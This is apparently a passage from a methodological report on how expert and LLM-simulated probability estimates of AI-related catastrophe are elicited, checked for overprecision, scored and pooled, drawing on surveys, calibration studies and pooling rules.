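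### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may partly reflect real doubt about what very capable AI would mean for crime. But Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart the answers can be.

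When a model multiplies probabilities, a small difference between experts' estimates can change the result a lot. Estimates of 90% and 99% give results that differ by a tenth, but estimates of 1% and 10%, which are also nine percentage points apart, give results that differ by a factor of ten. An analyst who wants to know which disagreements matter should therefore compare ratios.

The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The reasoning is that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less certain. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the tendency was strong in some experts and almost absent in others.

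This result is about agreement with the group, and Murray and colleagues stress that all nine experts might be far from the truth. A lone expert with a narrow range may be overprecise, or may know something the others don't. Part of the correlation might also arise because the team measured both width and distance by subtraction, and large quantities tend to produce both wide ranges and large disagreements.

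Some individual answers contained errors that an average would have hidden. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for a factor and gave an estimate a third of that value, which implied that AI would make the attackers much weaker. Another gave the same estimate at all five difficulty levels. Checking the answers against the written reasons after the first round is an easy way to catch such mistakes while the experts can still correct them.

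### Simulated experts

Nine experts took so long over one risk model that SaferAI tried using a large language model (LLM) for the others. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had it answer as each of them. The team could compare the results with human estimates for ransomware against small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%.

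Such differences multiply, so if two of the quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be only 9% of what it should be (an illustration, not SaferAI's result). In the actual comparison, the human experts expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of real agreement because all five were the same LLM with different instructions. They sometimes estimated less danger from an AI system that could solve harder tasks than from one that could solve only easier tasks, which makes no sense if the stronger system can also do everything the weaker one can. A second round, which is supposed to help human panels, made little difference to the quality of the simulated experts' estimates.

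In the scenarios without human estimates, the LLM often replaced ranges that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In two of the nine scenarios, estimated total risk was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower ranges and partly to the LLM's prediction that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. One human expert reviewed all of the LLM's estimates for plausibility, but a range can look plausible and still be too narrow.

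The human estimates may be wrong, so the comparison cannot show which group was closer to the truth. It suggests using LLMs for drafts and for probabilities that humans will check, but being cautious about the ranges LLMs give. Ranges matter most for estimating how uncertain the total is. SaferAI advises against using any of its exact figures for decisions yet.

### Two large surveys

Saeri and colleagues ran an MIT-led Delphi study in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years, and later saw the group's answers and reasons.

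The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

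The figure of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the average opinion of people like those on its panel, though readers could easily mistake it for the range of the risk. With ten times as many similar experts, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width, even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

The 18 risks also can't simply be combined, because a single disaster could count under several categories. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

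The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

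| Survey and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, no new safeguards (mean) | 21.5% | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (median expert) | – | 62% | – |
| The same survey: over 10% of humanity dies, slow progress (median expert) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same survey: over 10% of humanity dies, rapid progress (median expert) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

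Any of these probabilities could appear in a headline as the chance of an AI catastrophe. The 21.5% and 0.08% figures differ mostly because they describe different events, since 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress also multiplies the probability by about 12 for 2030 and by 5 for 2100. The 10% in the last row assumes rapid progress, so a modeller can multiply it by the chance of rapid progress but would be wrong to treat it as an overall risk.

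Different definitions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. LEAP's experts also said that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 16% by then, which is approximate because both figures are medians. The MIT panel gave a higher probability by 2030 to a single category of risk, even though its financial threshold was the same and its threshold for deaths was far higher. However, its definition also included harms to democracy and privacy, and a few very high answers can raise a mean more than a median. The panel may also have been more worried to begin with.

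### Disagreement that survives discussion

The 250-fold gap that Lohn cites between "concerned" and "skeptic" forecasters comes from an earlier study by the institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group were experts in the field, and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. After long discussions, their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, still about 170-fold apart. This is evidence that informed people can remain far apart after explaining their reasons to each other at length. It does not show how much experts disagree in general, because the institute chose participants for their opposing views.

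The two groups agreed more closely on a broader question. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. A modeller who finds such a gap can ask both groups about each step separately to find out whether they disagree about the arrival of powerful AI, its behaviour or humanity's ability to recover.

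The institute found similar resistance in a larger 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely brought specialists and superforecasters closer together, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The format may have contributed, since some participants later said they had lost energy by the time the two groups exchanged views, and one had wanted calls instead of written comments. Still, a workshop discussion can be useful even if second-round estimates don't converge. If an expert keeps her answer after hearing the strongest objection to it, the remaining disagreement is less likely to come from a misunderstanding.

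### How wording changes the answers

The largest effect of wording in this research comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. When the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was below 1 in 10 million, roughly a million times lower.

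Both versions may have misled people, because percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99 and examples of very rare events suggest tiny ones. The odds version also came with the examples, so the experiment can't show whether the odds format or the examples mattered more. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an answer by a factor of about a thousand.

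Breaking a risk into steps is practical because it lets experts estimate probabilities of a familiar size. Most of Carlsmith's inputs lie between 40% and 80%, where people use percentages every day, and an expert never has to choose directly between 0.01% and 1%. When an input is very small, the modeller can ask for it both as a percentage and as odds. If the answers differ tenfold, the expert has no stable estimate, and the modeller should use a wider range.

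The answer choices on a form also affect people's estimates. One questionnaire about existential risk from AI offered 14 answers below 10% but only two above 90%, which suggests to respondents that low answers are normal. The five levels of harm in the MIT study could have had the opposite effect, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. Someone with no opinion who did this would give 20% to catastrophe. The panel did not simply do this, since its average severity for the worst risks was well above the middle of the scale. But the tendency could still have raised the smaller probabilities, including those that stayed above 5% with safeguards in place.

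*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of asking about an uncertain quantity. One gives people fixed categories and asks for the probability of each. The other asks for values, such as the amount the quantity has a 90% chance of staying below. Asking for values avoids the need to choose category boundaries, which caused problems for Saeri and colleagues. They originally counted financial losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after testing showed that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit any level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

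### Who agrees to take part

Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. SaferAI's response rate was similar, at nine of 43. People who consider AI risk serious are probably more willing to spend hours on such a study, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the invited experts answer and give an average risk of 20%, while the others would have averaged 10%. The average for everyone invited would be 12%, but the researchers could not learn this by questioning the respondents more carefully.

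Letting experts choose their subjects adds a second selection effect. Someone who has spent years on one danger may rate it higher than an expert in another field would. In the MIT study, every expert, whatever their field, also named the three risks that worried them most, which provides a partial check. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but only 20th for severity among those who claimed to know about it. The two questions measured different things, so the gap might also reflect concerns that the severity scale missed.

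The tournament's experts were selected too, with the institute choosing 80 from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of these experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). Some of the gap between the groups' estimates may therefore come from who applied and who stayed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so past accuracy does not settle which group to believe.

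A larger panel recruited in the same way has the same bias, and its narrower confidence interval makes the bias harder to notice. Learning about the people who refuse helps more. A modeller can ask them one short question, such as whether they think the risk is above or below 5%. Someone who would never complete 50 estimates may answer that. If those who refused are much less worried than the panel, she can report the two groups separately or weight the answers to match the field as a whole. If they also ignore the short question, she can calculate how the total would change if their estimates were much lower or much higher, and widen the range accordingly.

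## Checking whether experts' ranges are too narrow

An expert can follow a careful procedure and still give ranges that are too narrow. To check, a modeller can ask the expert for 80% ranges on questions whose answers the modeller already knows or will soon learn. The expert's hit rate is the share of these ranges that contain the answer. A hit rate far below 80% means the expert is overprecise, and one far above 80% means the ranges are too wide.

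Chance can strongly affect the results of a short test. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten 80% ranges, six or fewer will contain the true answer about 12% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Six out of ten is therefore weak evidence that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but five out of ten is fairly strong evidence.

### Experiments on overprecision

Psychologists have run this test many times, often with general-knowledge questions such as the length of the Nile. A much-cited early example is *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982. According to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), they got a 50% range from people by asking for one value that the truth had a 25% chance of falling below and another that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*,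 cite this and later work for the finding that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, rather than the nine times in ten expected of calibrated people.

A low hit rate can mean that people's ranges are too narrow on average, but it can also come from setting widths erratically, because the ranges that are too narrow lose more hits than the ones that are too wide gain. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) separated the two causes in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*. They found that erratic widths explained part of the overconfidence, but the main cause was that ranges were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a normal distribution, 80% ranges that narrow contain the truth about 39% of the time.

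How overconfident people appear depends heavily on how the question is asked. A blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people gave 80% ranges in two ways. When people gave the whole range at once, it contained the true value 39% of the time. This rose to 57% when they separately named a value they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high, although the two methods should produce the same range. Soll and Klayman also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were. These results suggest that people know more about their own uncertainty than their ranges reflect. This matters for AI risk because the inputs to a multiplicative model are probabilities of events, and an expert might give reasonable probabilities for the steps but put far too narrow a range around each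 one.

Professional experts do somewhat better when the questions are about their own field and the format helps them. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested 45 specialists in epidemiology and public health on rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists on populations of marine invertebrates. Across three studies, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time on average, with an uncertainty interval of about 60% to 76.5%, which is entirely below 80%. In two of the studies, the four-question format that IDEA uses did better than a format with questions only for a low value, a high value and a best guess. The estimated benefit was moderate and its confidence interval reached almost to zero, so the evidence for the fourth question is promising but not conclusive.

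Expertise alone does not stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. Experts are more accurate than novices, but according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan* they also give narrower ranges, so the two groups are often about equally overprecise. A lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback helps, but few people get such feedback, and nobody gets it about AI catastrophes.

Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, offer an explanation for why people's ranges are too narrow. In their experiments, people's distributions roughly matched the randomness in the real data, but people did not widen them further for their own ignorance, such as not knowing where the distribution was centred. They were aware of this ignorance but did not know how to include it. If ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about AI risk, as Lohn argues, experts have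 the most trouble accounting for the largest part of that uncertainty.

### Scoring rules

Experts can manipulate their hit rate by giving, for example, eight enormous ranges and two tiny ones to get exactly 80% on ten questions. The interval score is a better measure because it rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For an 80% range, it adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true value is 450. A range of 100 to 400 misses by 50, so it scores 300 + 10 × 50 = 800. Ranges of 50 to 500 and 0 to 1,000 both contain the true value, so their scores are just their widths, 450 and 1,000.

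For the probability of an event, the best-known measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, she expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if people do best by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

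A good average Brier score does not prove that an expert is calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat an example in which an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a coin that may be biased. Each toss scores 0.25 whether it lands heads or tails, so 100 heads in a row give the same total as 50 heads and 50 tails. A second forecaster who noticed the bias would score better, so Brier scores can still rank people who answer the same questions. To test whether one expert is calibrated, the modeller has to compare how often events happened with how often the expert said they would.

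### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke built such a comparison into the classical model, a method for weighting experts. Experts answer the study's main questions and also calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst will be able to check. For each quantity they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall into the lowest bin, 45% into each of the middle bins and 5% into the highest.

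Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, tests the hypothesis that each expert is calibrated. The analyst calculates 2N Σ s ln(s/p), which measures how far the observed shares s depart from the expected shares p over N questions, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that a calibrated expert would depart from the expected shares at least this much by chance. Here are scores for some invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

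| Expert | True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Anna | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Ben | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0.00014 |
| Clara | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 100% | 0.24 |

Clara's ranges contain every answer, but with only 20 questions the test can't reject the hypothesis that she is calibrated. The model therefore adds an information score, which is higher the more concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the span of all the experts' answers. An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, and experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight. Accuracy varies much more than information, so it mostly determines the weights. Even if Ben's information score were twice Anna's, he would get less than a thousandth of her weight.

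Many experts on real panels are like Ben. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions, on subjects including ice sheets and the spread of Asian carp.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when analysts set and graded the weights with the same questions, but that is an easy test. To check whether good answers to calibration questions predict good answers to other questions, Colson and Cooke (2017) also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions, graded them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

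With these splits, however, performance weights had only 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weights. They scored better overall because their distributions were narrower, with about twice the information. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since accuracy scores within one panel commonly differ by factors of thousands. Even so, an advantage that comes from narrower ranges matters to anyone whose main fear is overprecision. In one study, from San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights however the analysts split the questions.

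Earlier checks gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for the missing question. He found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts then deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast for the missing tail falls from 50% to 32%, although neither expert's knowledge has changed. The objection is sound, but Cooke is defending his own method, and a check by people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

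All these tests compare some calibration questions with others, and analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions a study was about. The method should work best when the calibration questions closely resemble the study's main questions. For a model of AI-assisted ransomware, analysts could ask about the total loss from cybercrime that the FBI reports each year. It was nearly $21 billion in 2025, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. It is hard to think of any calibration question that closely resembles the permanent loss of human control.

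### Widening a range

Cooke's method gives less weight to experts whose ranges are too narrow, but it doesn't widen their ranges. A modeller with only a few experts may want to widen the ranges instead. Suppose an expert's 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and her errors follow a normal distribution on the scale in use. An 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the midpoint, but a range that contains the truth half the time extends only 0.67. The half-width must therefore be multiplied by 1.28 / 0.67, or about 1.9.

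For a probability, the modeller should make the correction in log-odds. For example, an input of 40% might have an 80% range of 25% to 57%, which means the odds could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Multiplying the half-width in log-odds by 1.9 turns the factor of two into 2^1.9, or about 3.7, and widens the range to 15% to 71%.

Applied to the hit rates in the experiments above, the same calculation gives quite different corrections.

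| Hit rate of 80% ranges | Where it comes from | Multiply the half-width by |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' experts | 1.3 |
| 57% | Low and high values named separately | 1.6 |
| 50% | The worked example | 1.9 |
| 39% | Whole range at once | 2.5 |

The factor depends on the assumed distribution. The proportional stretch that analysts often use with IDEA would give 80/50 = 1.6 instead of 1.9, which is right only if the truth is spread evenly. The factor is larger for distributions with fatter tails than the normal, such as 2.1 for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The factor also depends on the confidence level. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide, so a single factor for all three would have made some of them worse.

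A correction based on a short test is unreliable too. If an expert's ranges contain 10 of 20 correct answers, her long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the correct factor for widening her ranges from 3.7 down to 1.2. Using one factor for the whole panel is safer than calculating one for each member.

Widening an expert's ranges is the wrong remedy when all her misses are on the same side. If she always guesses too low, her midpoint is wrong, and stretching the range in both directions adds a lot of useless width below it. If she has already widened her ranges after learning about overprecision, the modeller would be correcting the same fault twice. If a range describes how far an estimate might move with more study, hit rates on questions about rivers or disease rates don't directly measure that movement.

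*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a comment by the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who was sceptical of such formulas. He said he did not know the literature very well, but his impression was that overprecision is "a psychological problem" and that no mathematical fix works consistently. He thought some changes to how people make their judgements might help a lot, which fits the large effect of question format. A modeller who can still reach her experts should ask them again in a better format before widening their ranges. If she has to use a formula, she should report results with both the original and the widened ranges.

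### Forecasters' record on AI

General-knowledge questions can show whether experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but their forecasts about AI are more relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. In its review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute found that both superforecasters and domain experts had badly underestimated AI progress.

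| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
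| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, and a forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. The table is therefore closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. That mistake is still serious for anyone using these forecasts to estimate when dangerous AI might arrive.

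The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the forecasters did not underrate new technology in general, and a correction based on their AI record would have made their climate forecasts worse.

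Across all 38 questions, the average forecaster did much better than educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, where such rules tend to do well. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but there was no good evidence that even the median beat extending the trend.

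Although forecasters have had time to learn from these surprises, the institute reported in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is still underestimating progress on benchmarks. A modeller who uses these experts for the first step in Carlsmith's chain, whether powerful AI becomes possible by a certain date, should consider raising the central estimate as well as widening the range, though not mechanically, because a system that scores high on benchmarks can still be far from able to do a scientist's or a strategist's job.

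The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

### Why small probabilities are hard to test

As the Bostrom question shows, when an unlikely event doesn't happen, the result barely distinguishes between the forecasters who called it unlikely. If a catastrophe does not happen by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.08% gets 0.00000064. Both scores are excellent, although the forecasts differ by a factor of more than twelve.

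Many questions together can separate such forecasts, but it takes a surprising number. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each event in a long list, and a critic thinks the right figure is 3%. The usual formula sets the test so that it wrongly rejects a true 1% no more than 5% of the time and detects a true 3% at least 80% of the time. The number of independent questions needed is

n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² / 0.02² ≈ 240.

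With 240 questions, the expert expects 2.4 of the events to happen and the critic expects 7.2. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 260 questions. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes about ten times as many.

The questions also have to be independent, but the outcomes in questions about AI going wrong share many causes. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05 (an invented figure), 240 questions would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

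In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine scoring two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never reports anything below 1%, so he exaggerates every risk below that level. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect the exaggeration in practice.

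Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, and chance differences in which events happen affect the scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability under 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either scoring rule. Using only such rare events would reduce the number to roughly 1,000. An insurer with decades of records might have that many, but AI forecasters have no comparable records. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds for AI catastrophe, even though their numbers overstate how hard it is in general to detect such a difference in skill.

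They also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts of rare events upwards. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely, a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of her range, though they add in a footnote that a proper rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, which may be well above its median. Reporting the mean does not distort the forecast. In the earlier example of the two tickets, the fair price for the poorly understood event depended on the expert's mean of 5%, not her median of 1%.

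Extinction forecasts also can't be scored in time. If extinction happens, no one is left to score them, and if it doesn't, a forecast for 2100 can't be scored until 2100. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because at most one of the scenarios will come true. The 2022 tournament partly avoided the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers have found that it works as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that where evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the medians of the last tournament. Estimates could then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

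### From short questions to long ones

Nobody can test long-term forecasts directly, but calibration on short-term questions may help in judging them. The best direct evidence, from the tournament, is discouraging. Correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the rest.

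Short-term skill could still be relevant. Most participants were quite skilled, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, and 38 questions are too few to measure individual skill well. Both facts would make a modest relationship hard to detect. Also, only some of the questions were about AI.

Another reason for caution is that improvements in calibration don't always carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) taught people to give better-calibrated probabilities, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Calibration may well also fail to carry over from forecasts of next year's benchmark scores to forecasts of the end of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who then predicts that aliens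 will land within a year, which few people would believe.

On the other hand, overprecision appears in so many fields and kinds of people that it would be strange if it disappeared on harder questions. Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute it to people failing to allow for their own ignorance, which suggests it should be worst where people know least. Some short-term questions also bear directly on long-term ones. A forecaster who has been surprised by AI progress every year has probably misunderstood something that will also matter over the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, skill at earlier forecasts is evidence of skill at later ones.

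The connection is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of milestones. In the institute's study of 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two sides looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of 20.

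If an expert's ranges are too narrow on short-term questions about AI, the modeller has good reason to widen the expert's long-term ranges by at least as much as the short-term ones needed, unless the misses were all on one side. If the short-term ranges are well calibrated, the modeller has reason to trust the expert on similar questions, but not to keep the long-term ranges narrow. In Carlsmith's chain, a good record on AI milestones would be some reason to trust an expert's range for the first step, but very little reason to trust it for the fifth, the permanent loss of human control. The modeller should use a wide range for the fifth step, whoever supplies the estimate.

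## Combining experts and carrying uncertainty through the model

After the interviews, a modeller may have nine experts' probabilities for each of six steps, with a range around each probability. To get a single result, she has to combine (or "pool") the experts' estimates and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The result can depend heavily on which pooling rule she uses and whether she pools before or after multiplying.

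### Four pooling rules

The table applies four common rules to two invented panels of three experts. The panels differ only in their most sceptical member, who says 1% in one and 0.01% in the other.

| Rule | How to calculate it | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.01%, 10%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Median | The middle probability | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p/(1 − p), converted back to a probability | 9.4% | 2.2% |
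| Extremising | Raise the pooled odds to a power above 1 (here 1.5), then convert back | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the experts' log-odds. If one expert's answer changes from 1% to 0.01%, the geometric mean falls substantially, while the arithmetic mean barely changes and the median stays the same if both answers are below it. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high answers. If one expert in ten says 90%, the panel's mean cannot be below 9%. A modeller who has tested her experts can also weight them by performance instead of equally.

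The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose one expert gives 10% and another 50%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each expert multiplies her odds by four. With the geometric mean of odds, the modeller gets 57% whether she pools before or after this update. With the plain mean, she gets 63% if she pools first and 55% if the experts update first.

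However, the plain mean is also consistent if she treats the experts as rival theories and gives more weight to the one who assigned the evidence a higher probability. In this example, the second expert's weight should rise from 50% to 66%, and the mean after the update is then also 63%.

The geometric mean of odds also beat both the plain mean and the median in two large evaluations of forecasting data. These evaluations could only use questions that already had answers, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophes. Jaime Sevilla, who studies AI forecasting, cites them in recommending the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining experts' overall judgements. He recommends the plain mean for combining models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive.

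The case for extremising is that experts may each hold different evidence. If two people start at 50% and independently find evidence that moves them to 75%, someone who knew both pieces would be at 90%. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project found that extremising made pooled forecasts of world events more accurate. But if both people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 75%. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so extremising their answers is hard to justify. It would also push any estimate below 50% lower, and 50% is a poor starting point for a rare event.

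### When a plain mean is right

An example from the discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, shows what can go wrong with the geometric mean. A player tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%.

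The mean is 25%, which is the player's actual chance of winning. If she gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, she should play, because she will gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so a player who relied on it would refuse a good bet.

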